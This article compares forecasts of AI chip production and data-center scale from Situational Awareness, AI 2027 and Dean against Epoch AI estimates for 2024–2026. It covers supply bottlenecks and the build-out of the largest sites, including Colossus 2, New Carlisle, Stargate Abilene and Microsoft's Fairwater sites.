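Companies sold about 5.3 million H100e in 2024, just within Aschenbrenner's range of 5 to 10 million. His forecast of "tens of millions" for 2026 is broad and almost certain to be right, since sales reached 11 million by June and had been rising for years.

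Dean's estimate of 5 million H100e for 2024 production is very close to Epoch AI's count. His estimate of the total stock that year was too high, mostly because he assumed that 2 million H100e already existed from before 2023. That would take more than 6 million of Nvidia's A100s, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 700,000 in 2022. Its data doesn't cover earlier years, but Nvidia would have to have sold more than 5 million A100s before 2022 to make up the difference.

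Dean's production figure for 2025 was too low, at 11 million compared with actual sales of 13 million. By this measure, reality was nearly three months ahead of the forecast, compared with less than two months when measured by the year-end stock.

By mid-2026 the stock was about two months ahead of the forecast, at 31 million compared with 27 million. The 31 million figure counts chips sold. If chips take a quarter to install, only about 25 million were running, about a month behind the forecast.

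To reach 40 million, the stock has to grow by another 9 million H100e after June. If quarterly sales stayed at their first-half average, the stock was about 36.5 million at the end of September, leaving 3.5 million to add in the last quarter. If sales instead kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock was already between 38 and 39 million, leaving little more than 1 million. Companies sold about 4 million in the last quarter of 2025, so even adding 3.5 million should be easy.

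On the slower path, the total passes 40 million in late November 2026 and ends the year at 42 million, less than a month ahead of Dean's forecast. On the faster path, it passes 40 million in mid-October and ends the year at about 48 million, nearly three months ahead. The forecast could still turn out slightly too high. If the mid-2026 total was 29 million and sales then stopped growing, the year would end at about 38 million, less than a month behind the forecast. Retired chips can't change the result much, because everything in Epoch AI's data from 2022 adds up to only 0.3 million H100e.

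Shipments of Google's chips give some reason to expect the faster path. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled from the second to the third quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100e. However, Broadcom's third fiscal quarter ends around the start of August. If Epoch AI means that quarter, most of the increase came before July and is already included in the 31 million.

AI 2027's forecast that China would have 3 million H100e in mid-2026 also looks accurate. Using customs records and Chinese production, Epoch AI estimates that about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. Ten percent of the world total of 31 million H100e is 3.1 million. Customs records don't reliably capture smuggled chips, so China's actual stock could be larger.

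H100e may also understate how useful the new chips are. Li estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. His measure of agent capacity also accounts for memory and the connections between chips.

### Which part of the model was too cautious

Nvidia's sales provide a separate check on each of Dean's two growth rates. From the first three quarters of 2024 to the same quarters of 2025, the computing power Nvidia sold grew 2.9-fold. Dean's figures imply that a B200 has about twice the processor area of an H100. If a B300 is the same size as a B200, and an H20 is the same size as an H100, the total processor area sold grew about 2.0-fold and the computing power per unit of area grew about 1.4-fold.

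Dean's 1.35 for efficiency therefore looks about right. Part of the 1.4 comes from Nvidia selling fewer of the deliberately slow H20s, and excluding them, efficiency grew only about 1.2-fold. He was too cautious about production, since even the lower estimate of 2.0 is well above his 1.65.

Packaging data supports this. Epoch AI cites industry estimates that TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Average capacity over the year roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025. Dean predicted that doubling and was right to expect TSMC to beat its own plan. But he then mistakenly divided by 1.2 to account for manufacturing difficulty, which doesn't show up in the number of chips sold, at least for 2025.

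### Packaging and memory ran short, as Dean expected

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor wafers. Packaging and memory were therefore the main limits on production, as Dean had forecast.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four companies used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. Their share of that capacity then fell to 80 to 85 percent as TSMC expanded it.

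Memory became the bottleneck in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. All three suppliers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) are effectively sold out. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and for the machines that print the circuits.

Memory supply grew quickly. By Micron's estimates, the world market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, close to the doubling that Dean assumed before his adjustment, although higher prices may account for some of the increase. American companies also got memory that would otherwise have gone to China. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks there in December 2024 alone, just before new US export controls largely closed that market. Dean's model doesn't include this one-time shift in supply.

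The shortage has made memory a larger part of the cost of making AI chips. The four companies' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI found that memory's share of component spending rose from 52 percent at the start of 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025.

Whether Dean was right about wafers is less clear. AI chips' 12 percent share of wafers in 2025 matches two doublings of his 3 percent figure for 2023, so he judged demand well. But he also pointed to spare production capacity, which didn't last. Epoch AI describes the supply of advanced wafers as heavily used in 2024 and 2025, and its *AI Chip Components* lists wafers, packaging and memory as in tight supply since 2023.

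AI companies could still get wafers by outbidding phone and computer makers, which use the same production lines. They could not do this for memory and packaging, because AI chips already used nearly all of both. Wafers therefore became expensive to secure earlier than Dean expected, but there is little sign that they limited production through 2025. Epoch AI expects them to become a more serious limit over the next few years, as Rubin and other new chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometer process. Dean expected that limit after 2027, but it may arrive sooner.

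### Google's chips and Nvidia's Rubin

Dean modeled Nvidia's chips and assumed that other companies' chips would improve and grow in number at a similar rate. He estimated that Nvidia supplied about 60 percent of the world's new computing power in both 2023 and 2024. His 2023 estimate was too low, since Epoch AI's figures show about 1.1 million H100 equivalents from Nvidia and 0.2 million from Google, the largest rival in Dean's account. His 2024 estimate was close to the actual share of 63 percent, and Nvidia's share was still 62 percent in the first three quarters of 2025.

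Google grew faster than the smaller makers, and its share of sales rose from about 14 percent in 2024 to 19 percent in the first three quarters of 2025. Its 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 was about 2.5 times its figure a year earlier, so it has kept up with the overall market.

New chip designs are arriving on time too. Broadcom reported in September 2026 that it had begun production shipments of Google's TPU 8i and started shipping OpenAI's first chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Dean expected the leading AI company to develop its own specialized chips in 2027, so OpenAI is slightly early. Broadcom's chief executive called the TPU 8i at least comparable to Rubin, though his company sells the TPU 8i.

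Dean expected Rubin to enter mass production in late 2026, and it was on schedule. Epoch AI reported in October that Nvidia had recently started shipping Rubin but had recorded no sales of it by the end of its financial quarter in July. The 31 million H100e sold by mid-2026 therefore included no Rubin chips.

Rubin matters much more for the 2027 forecast of 100 million H100e. Starting from a stock of 42 to 48 million at the end of 2026, companies would have to sell another 52 to 58 million in one year, roughly two to two and a half times as many as in 2026. They can do this if sales keep growing at the rate You measured, but they would have to do it during a memory shortage and with Rubin, a new chip that also needs TSMC's scarcest wafers.

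## The size of the largest single site

The cluster table in *Situational Awareness* forecasts one training cluster of about 1 million H100e and 1 GW in about 2026, and one ten times as large in about 2028. The largest single site is a better test of these forecasts than the world stock, which could match a forecast even if companies scattered the chips over hundreds of small buildings. Judged by the largest site, the 2026 forecast was accurate. That site passed 1 GW in about March 2026 and 1 million H100e in about June, and the target date was August. The 2028 forecast looks much too high, because no site that Epoch AI tracks is due to reach even 3 GW by then.

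### Measuring a data center from above

Companies rarely publish the size of their data centers, so Epoch AI estimates it. It finds sites through announcements, news reports and permits, then studies satellite images of them. An AI data center looks different from a warehouse because its chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment covers the roof or the surrounding ground. It also usually has a row of diesel backup generators and a substation nearby.

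The cooling equipment also shows roughly how large the site is. The electricity that goes into the chips comes out as heat, so the cooling capacity limits how much power they can use. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, then estimates their cooling capacity with a model it fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. For example, a Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimates their capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to almost exactly the same capacity. Epoch AI then subtracts an allowance for other sources of heat, such as power supplies and lighting, to get IT power.

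A chip count is more reliable, but Epoch AI can rarely get one. It has one for Colossus 2, the Memphis data center of SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public, lists three batches of Nvidia chips with about 440,000 processors and 830 MW of server power. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for other computing hardware, for a total of 946 MW. As a check, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the cooling equipment visible in June 2026 could support about 850 MW and the gas turbines about 900 MW.

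If Epoch AI knows a site's power but not its chips, it assumes the owner installed the chips it was buying about three months earlier. The H100e figure for such a site includes any error in the power estimate and any error in this assumption.

According to Epoch AI, about 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Power in Aschenbrenner's table grows by that factor in three and a half months, so a result that appears two or three months early could be on time. Estimates should be more accurate for sites with several sources. For Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's site in Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. The method has also produced at least one absurd estimate, 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, because Epoch AI mistook the building's air-cooled condensers for cooling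 towers.

The cooling model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious cooling equipment outside, and one of the two largest sites is Amazon's.

### The largest sites at the end of 2026

On 6 November 2026, the largest site was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon operates for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists it at about 1,037 MW of operating IT power. Colossus 2 was second with 946 MW and Stargate Abilene third with 824 MW.

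By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which put the site back in first place. The increase probably came from a new building, Building 3, about half of which seems to have started running early. In August, Epoch AI had projected that Building 3 would add 585 MW and 712,000 H100e by February 2027. The November increase was 300 MW and 363,000 H100e, or 51 percent of each.

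The table lists the five largest sites by IT power. Facility power is IT power multiplied by Epoch AI's default PUE, which is 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies, except at Abilene, where it is 147 MW multiplied by eight buildings.

| Site | Users | IT power | Facility power | H100e | Facility watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,740 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
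| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,240 MW | 818,000 | 1,520 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,180 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,150 |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 810 MW | 770,000 | 1,050 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 636 MW | 760 MW | 769,000 | 990 |

The ranking of sites by power depends on whether cooling is counted. On 6 November, Colossus 2 had less IT power than New Carlisle but probably more facility power, which includes cooling, at about 1,320 MW compared with 1,240 MW.

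Some of this capacity is an educated guess. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts the site's last two buildings, with 127 MW, because enough time has passed since their roofs went on, though the latest satellite image, from June, shows them unfinished. At Abilene, Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* assumes that the other two were running by November. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* adds 205 MW on 30 November, based mostly on documents about when two gas plants would be ready. Without these additions, New Carlisle would have 910 MW, Abilene 618 MW and Prometheus 471 MW.

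### Was there a 1 GW site in 2026?

New Carlisle was probably the first site to pass 1 GW of facility power, the measure that Aschenbrenner's forecast uses. It reached 910 MW of IT power in March 2026, which is 1,092 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2 and just over 1 GW even at a PUE of 1.1. Epoch AI also put the site at 1.1 GW when it was about that size. Measured against a forecast date of August 2026, the forecast came true nearly five months early.

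In August, the largest site was Colossus 2 with about 1,320 MW, three months ahead of the forecast. Counting only its IT power, 946 MW, it was about half a month behind. By the end of November, Aschenbrenner's curve had risen to 1.4 GW and Colossus 2 to about 1.74 GW, a lead of a little over two months. If Colossus 2's true PUE is 1.2, the lead was less than one month.

### Was there a site with a million H100e?

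Colossus 2 reached an estimated 1,112,000 H100e in June 2026, two months before Aschenbrenner's target date for 1 million. The table below compares each record since September 2024 with his curve, which runs from 100,000 H100e in August 2024 to 1 million in August 2026. "On time" means within a month of the curve's date.

| Date | Record-holder | H100e | Forecast for that date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
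| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 106,000 | on time |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 180,000 | 1 month early |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 268,000 | 1 month early |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 388,000 | 383,000 | on time |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 471,000 | 476,000 | on time |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 686,000 | 635,000 | on time |
| June 2026 | Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 825,000 | on time |
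| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 825,000 | 3 months early |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,400,000 | on time |

Aschenbrenner's values were very close, though he called them back-of-the-envelope numbers. He deserves little credit for the 2024 value, since work on Colossus 1 began in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, and his essay came out in June. The values for 2025 and 2026 were real forecasts.

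The table makes the forecast look better than it should, because each row shows the record just after a jump. By Epoch AI's dates, Fairwater Atlanta and Colossus 2 expanded within a day of each other in mid-June 2026. Just before that, the record was 686,000 H100e, about two months behind the curve. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its dates for record-holders to be right within three months, and 80 percent of its computing estimates for them to be right within a factor of 1.3.

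In June, Epoch AI listed Meta Prometheus as the largest site, with 760,000 H100e at the end of May. By October it had cut that estimate to 419,000, so Prometheus never held the record. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* now puts that site at 388,000 H100e in October 2025, up from an earlier estimate of 370,000.

### How much power an H100e needs

Aschenbrenner assumes 1,000 watts per H100e, so his power and computing forecasts would be the same prediction if every site matched that figure, but real sites differ. In August 2024, Colossus 1 had 35 MW of IT power for 25,000 H100e, or 1,400 watts each, and cooling raised the total to nearly 2,000 watts each. At that rate, a site with 100,000 H100s needed almost 200 MW, about twice what his table gave for 2024.

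The four Nvidia sites among the five largest need 810 to 880 watts of IT power per H100e, or about 990 to 1,180 watts with cooling. The round number in Situational Awareness was therefore about right for 2026 but too low for 2024, when chips did less work per watt. Dean's average of 700 watts for 2026 is well below the figures for all five sites.

New Carlisle needs about 1,520 watts per H100e because it runs on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, so it ranked first for IT power in early November with only 818,000 H100e, fewer than Colossus 2 or Abilene. A forecast made only in gigawatts would have counted New Carlisle as a success in March, although the site's computing power still hasn't reached a million H100e.

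### Computing power is growing faster than electrical power

Situational Awareness forecast tenfold growth every two years, which is 3.16-fold a year, or a doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, which also means doubling every seven months. Because the record has only about ten data points, Epoch reran the calculation 1,000 times with random errors in the data. Most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, so the forecast is well within that range.

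That analysis dates from June, before Epoch AI confirmed that Colossus 2 had passed a million H100e. The record grew almost fifteenfold from Colossus 1 in September 2024 to Colossus 2 at the end of November 2026, which is again 3.3-fold a year.

The record for IT power at a single site has grown more slowly than the record for computing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. In Aschenbrenner's table, power and computing grow at the same rate because he kept the watts per H100-equivalent constant.

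In a note to the table in Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected that if chips unexpectedly became much more efficient, companies would use the same amount of power and get more computing out of it. So far, computing at the largest sites has instead stayed on his curve, while power has grown more slowly. The largest site was about six months ahead of his power forecast in September 2024, when it used old, power-hungry chips, but most of that lead has gone.

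### Sites with more than one user

Aschenbrenner predicted the size of training clusters, but a site isn't necessarily used as a single training cluster. Colossus 2 is the clearest example, because SpaceXAI shares it with Anthropic and with Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Epoch AI doesn't know how the three companies divide the chips. Anthropic began using the site in June 2026, the same month the site passed a million H100e, so a single company may never have had a million H100e available there.

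A stricter test would count only sites with a single user. New Carlisle has a single user and still passes the 1 GW test in March. For computing power, the best candidate is Abilene, which Epoch AI expects to host OpenAI's largest cluster. If the last two buildings are running, Abilene reached about 1,019,000 H100e in November, between two and three months late. Counting only the six buildings that Oracle confirmed in September, it had 764,000 H100e, nearly four months late.

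Even at these sites, some of the chips may be running finished models rather than training new ones. A company could also make up a shortfall by linking several sites, though Epoch AI considers this uncommon. On the fairest reading, the hardware for a million-H100e cluster existed in 2026, on time or a few months late depending on who has to control it.

### The largest site in China

AI 2027 forecasts that China will have concentrated 2 million H100e and 2 GW at one site by February 2027. No Chinese site in Epoch AI's data comes close. Epoch estimates that Alibaba's Zhangbei site had about 130,000 H100e in January 2026. It puts Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000, about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity before the November increase.

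Epoch AI covers China less thoroughly than the United States, so it could have missed a larger site. But 2 million H100e would be about two thirds of all the AI computing power China seems to have had in mid-2026. In AI 2027, the Chinese government deliberately pools the country's chips. Unless the actual government does the same, this forecast has almost no chance of coming true by February.

### The 10 GW forecast for 2028

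The largest project that Epoch AI tracks is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* lists one working building with 369 MW of IT power and projects eleven buildings with 2,263 MW by May 2028. Cooling would bring the total to about 2.7 GW. Aschenbrenner's table lists 10 GW for August 2028, so the largest site would be nearly 14 months behind that table.

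The forecast is closer for computing power. Epoch AI projects 4.5 million H100e for Fairwater Wisconsin, compared with the forecast 10 million, which puts the site about eight months behind the forecast. The site's nine buildings due in 2028 would need only about 420 watts of IT power per H100e, half as much as today's Nvidia sites. Other large projects are similar in size. Epoch AI expects Stargate's site in Shackelford County, Texas, to reach 4.2 million H100e, but only in the last quarter of 2028.

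The largest site will probably fall behind Aschenbrenner's curve in 2027. In June, Epoch AI predicted that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of that year, and that two big projects would then return the record to its trend. It has since lowered its forecasts for both. In October, it cut its forecast for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million H100e to 2.3 million, according to its *AI data centers updates*. If the site still opens in November 2027, as Epoch AI expected in June, it will be more than six months behind Aschenbrenner's curve. For the other project, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, Epoch AI had expected 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028. Its *Meta Hyperion* now projects 2.8 million at the end of 2028 and 5.2 million at the end of 2029.

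The past trend alone would suggest a much smaller miss. If the power record kept doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's present size, it would reach about 7 GW in August 2028, less than four months later than forecast. The known projects imply a sharp slowdown, but part of that slowdown may not be real. Epoch AI lists a future site only after construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely, so its data for 2028 leave out anything that companies haven't begun to build. Plans also change, as at Fairwater Wisconsin, where satellite images from May 2026 show Microsoft regrading the land for a new nine-building design.

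Epoch AI's data is much less likely to be missing a very large site among those already running. Epoch estimates that its data covered 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026 and 46 percent on 3 December. It added dozens of sites between those dates, but today's five largest were all already in its June data.

A company starting a new site now would have just enough time to build it by August 2028, which is 20 months away. SpaceXAI took less than 16 months to get Colossus 2 from land clearing to about 1.3 GW. But a 10 GW site would be more than seven times as large, and would need about half as much power as all 99 sites in Epoch AI's data combined (20.4 GW of facility capacity).

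A 10 GW site would cost about $300 billion at Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Situational Awareness did price its 2028 cluster in the hundreds of billions, but no company has yet committed that much to one site. Situational Awareness also mentioned a rumored $100 billion cluster that Microsoft and OpenAI wanted for 2028. At Epoch AI's rate, $100 billion would pay for only a little over 3 GW. Fairwater Wisconsin, which OpenAI will probably use, comes close to the rumored cluster, with a projected cost of $86 billion.

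SpaceX has the most ambitious plans. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that the company hopes to add about 13 GW in 2027 and already has 3.6 GW under construction. They consider the target possible and have identified more than 9 GW of capacity for it. Epoch AI may not count all of these projects yet. However, SpaceX is spreading the work over several sites. Even a single site with all 3.6 GW would be almost 11 months behind Aschenbrenner's forecast for August 2028, and a 10 GW site would require three quarters of the capacity SpaceX hopes to add in 2027.

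## Whether the big projects were built on schedule

The largest AI data centers have mostly opened late, by anywhere from a few months to more than a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) named five sites that would probably reach 1 GW in 2026 and gave an expected month for each. None of the five reached 1 GW in its expected month. Two have now reached it, a third probably has, and two are still short.

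Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 needed only one such site, so it came true anyway. Delays matter more for forecasts of a company's whole fleet, which depend on many projects opening on time.

### Five sites due to reach 1 GW

The November 2025 list is based on facility power, so a site can qualify with only 710 to 830 MW of IT power. The site listed as Microsoft Fayetteville, after the town in Georgia, is Fairwater Atlanta.

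| Site | Expected to reach 1 GW | Reached 1 GW | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months late |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months late |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026, "borderline" | no, about 0.76 GW | 0.24 GW short |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | no, about 0.81 GW | 0.19 GW short |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | July 2026 | about 1 November 2026, estimated | 3 to 4 months late |

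The dates in the third column are approximate, because capacity arrives several buildings at a time. New Carlisle went from about 750 MW to 1,090 MW in one step, and Colossus 2 from about 690 MW to 1,320 MW. Colossus 2 could have passed 1 GW at any time between early April and mid-June.

Even the earliest possible dates are too late. In February, generators were still unfinished at some of the buildings the New Carlisle site needed. Colossus 2 was well short of 1 GW in April. Abilene needs seven of its eight buildings to reach 1 GW, and Oracle, which owns the chips there, had delivered only six by September.

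Some lateness is unsurprising, because each of Epoch AI's dates is the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached the threshold. The date for Colossus 2 also matched the developer's own 12-month construction target, and such targets tend to be optimistic.

Of the two sites still below 1 GW, Fairwater Atlanta is too small and Prometheus is behind schedule. Epoch AI projects no further growth at Fairwater Atlanta, where all four of the buildings it attributes to Microsoft are running. Even with a PUE of 1.4, the site would have only 890 MW. On Epoch AI's current timeline, Prometheus will pass 1 GW in July 2027, 14 months late, or in January 2027 if its PUE is 1.4.

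### Stargate

OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced Stargate in January 2025, with a goal of $500 billion and 10 GW of data centers. In September 2025 they added five US sites, bringing the planned total to 7 GW and more than $400 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). They hoped to commit the full 10 GW by the end of 2025. By April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven US sites with a little over 9 GW planned, close to the 10 GW goal.

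The developer Crusoe began clearing land for the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, in May 2024, before Stargate itself existed. Oracle delivered the first racks of chips in June 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the first building was fully running in late September 2025 and the second in late December. Then progress slowed. The fourth building was due by March 2026, according to a regulatory filing, but on 22 April Oracle said that only 200 MW was operating, equivalent to two buildings. The third and fourth buildings probably started running in May, and the fifth and sixth were ready by September. Oracle gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI estimated 1 November because Building 8 looked roughly as complete in March as Building 3 had about seven months before it opened.

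OpenAI once planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, but by April 2026 it had dropped the expansion and said it would put the capacity at other locations. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site, also with Crusoe as developer. In June, Epoch AI expected that site to open in two stages, in September and November 2027. Together, the two sites will probably still hold about 2.1 GW, but less than 60 percent of that capacity will belong to Stargate.

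Developers broke ground on the other six US sites between mid-2025 and early 2026. The largest is in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, with 2.2 GW planned, followed by Shackelford County, Texas (2.0 GW), Saline Township, Michigan (1.4 GW), Port Washington, Wisconsin (1.3 GW), and Milam County, Texas (1.2 GW). All five are projected to be completed in the last quarter of 2028. The sixth, Lordstown, is mainly a factory for servers and data-center equipment.

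None of the six was operating in April 2026. Satellite images showed workers roofing the first buildings in Shackelford and Milam counties, and laying foundations in New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan. Shackelford will probably be the next site to open, and Epoch AI expected it to have about 310,000 H100e in January 2027.

The 2028 dates don't require unusually fast construction. Abilene went from cleared land to an estimated 1.2 GW in 29 months. Port Washington has about 33 months to reach slightly more than that, and the New Mexico site has about three years to reach almost twice as much. It will be harder for Stargate's partners to finance and equip all the sites at once. At least one of OpenAI's dates has already slipped. OpenAI had said Milam County and Lordstown could reach a combined 1.5 GW by 2027, but Epoch AI expects Milam to finish in late 2028 and gives no date for Lordstown.

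Stargate also has a site in the United Arab Emirates, owned by the Emirati company G42. Epoch AI's satellite record of the site starts in June 2025. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected a first phase of about 250,000 H100e at the start of December 2026 and 2 million H100e in January 2028.

### Colossus 1 and Colossus 2

SpaceXAI, then called xAI, built Colossus 1 faster than anyone had built an AI data center of that size. It filled a disused appliance factory in Memphis with 100,000 chips in 122 days, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*. Epoch AI's dates give a similar total of 131 days. Construction began on 24 April 2024, 25,000 H100s were running by 11 August, and all 100,000 were running by 2 September.

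The company expanded Colossus 1 to 276,000 H100e by July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that capacity fell to 209,000 H100e in September and October, while the company was replacing air-cooled chillers with cooling towers, and recovered in November. Colossus 1 has had 340 MW of IT power since then, with no visible expansion.

Work on Colossus 2 began in February 2025 with land clearing beside an existing building. Epoch AI dates the site's first 239 MW of IT power to October 2025, the next 251 MW to April 2026 and a further 456 MW to June. By the end of November 2026 the site had 1,246 MW. SpaceXAI reached 1 GW four months late, but the site now has an estimated 1,475,000 H100e, more than the 1.4 million that Epoch AI had projected for 2026 in November 2025.

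The rest of Building 3 should come next and would bring the site to 1,531 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI. In late October, Musk announced two more data centers for Southaven, just across the Mississippi border (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*). On 29 November he wrote that a new grid connection at Colossus 2 would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power" (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid*). That power would allow the site to run more chips, but Musk's post doesn't show that any more have been installed.

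### Amazon's New Carlisle

Amazon cleared the first land at New Carlisle in February 2024. It had seven buildings running by June 2025, and its cloud division's chief executive confirmed in October that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were in use there. Epoch AI estimates that four more buildings opened by late December and five more by 23 March 2026, which took the site past 1 GW.

After that, Amazon had only two more buildings to open, probably in October. The next phase has 14 buildings, which Epoch AI expects in March 2028, for a total of 1,925 MW of IT power. Epoch AI calculated that date by assuming that Amazon will need 22 months from laying foundations, as it did for the first 16 buildings.

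Based on satellite evidence, Amazon's Indiana site would need about 2.3 GW when finished, including cooling. That is close to the announced total of 2.2 GW reported in DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025).

### Meta's Prometheus and Hyperion

Meta's Prometheus is a collection of ordinary data centers, rented buildings and weatherproof tents across a business park in New Albany, Ohio. Work on its oldest buildings started in April 2022, long before the site became a single AI project. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Prometheus would come online in 2026, according to ETCentric's *Meta Power Play Includes Data Centers of Up to 5 Gigawatts*. The first buildings opened in the fall of 2025, and the site had 368 MW of IT power by January 2026.

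Meta then added nothing for seven months. In May, five of the tents looked structurally complete, but work continued around them and at the gas plant next door. Epoch AI raised its estimate to 471 MW after infrared drone video from 31 August showed heat coming from four of the six tents in that group. It expected eight more tents to start by the end of November, for 676 MW. Three rented buildings should follow in January, April and July 2027, and a last group of tents in mid-2028.

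In June 2026, Epoch AI was also too optimistic about Prometheus, projecting 1 million H100e there by October. It now estimates 770,000 for the end of November.

Hyperion, Meta's larger project, is in rural Louisiana and still has no operating capacity. Meta announced it in December 2024 as a $10 billion data center and began clearing land that month. On 13 July 2026, Meta raised the planned capacity from 2 GW to 5 GW and the planned investment to more than $50 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta expands colossal Hyperion AI supercluster plans to 5GW*.

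In September 2026, three of the site's buildings were complete and several others were nearly finished. But Epoch AI doesn't expect them to run until two gas plants beside the site are ready at the end of 2028, almost a year later than it first projected. At the end of 2029, the site should need only about 2.5 GW including cooling, half of what Meta has announced.

### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

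Fairwater is Microsoft's design for linked AI data centers. Crews started clearing land for the Georgia site in April 2023. The site began operating in October 2025 and connects directly to the one in Wisconsin, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025). The first two buildings had 321 MW of IT power, and the next two doubled that in June 2026. Epoch AI can see two more buildings under construction on the campus but doesn't know whether Microsoft will be the tenant. If it is, the site could still pass 1 GW.

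The Wisconsin project, at Mount Pleasant, began in July 2023. In September 2025 Microsoft had nearly finished the first building and promised to open it in early 2026, according to *Wisconsin Builds World's Most Powerful AI Datacenter* (Raffetto, 2025). It opened on 16 April 2026 with 369 MW, a month later than Epoch AI had expected. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that month that it was going live ahead of schedule, according to Baxtel, a data-center directory. His claim is hard to reconcile with the promise of early 2026, though Microsoft may have planned internally for a later date.

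The next building is due in February 2027. The remaining nine are due in May 2028, eight months after Epoch AI's earlier date of September 2027 for the whole site. The delay coincides with the change to a nine-building design. Microsoft had stopped for a redesign once before. Baxtel's *Hyperscale Data Center* records that Microsoft paused early work on another parcel in Mount Pleasant in January 2025 and restarted it that November.

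### Google's sites

Google spreads its AI chips over more sites than its competitors do, and none of its main sites is close to 1 GW. It usually adds one building at a time. At New Albany in Ohio, Google cleared land in March 2021 and opened four buildings with a total of 333 MW of IT power between April 2024 and October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Google New Albany*. A fifth building looked almost finished in May 2026, and Epoch AI expected it to open about three months later, but still counted only four in its September update.

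Epoch AI's *Google Columbus* lists 303 MW at a second Ohio site, where Google broke ground in October 2021. The first building opened in April 2024 and the latest in May 2026, and the next is due in July 2027. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 237 MW at a Nebraska site that Google started in November 2021. Across the Missouri River, Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* lists another 237 MW.

These four sites add up to 1,110 MW of IT power, or about 1.3 GW with cooling. Google can train models across neighboring campuses, so counting each campus separately may understate its training capacity. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* treats Google's Ohio sites as one cluster and cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that they exceed 1 GW, about half of it for AI.

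Google's projects have also been delayed. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected a fourth building at Omaha in January 2027, but it has since pushed that date back by a year. An image from May showed that the land for the building was still empty. Google's next large increase in computing power should come at a newer site, Goodnight, which was projected to have 2 million H100e in October 2027, more than any site has today.

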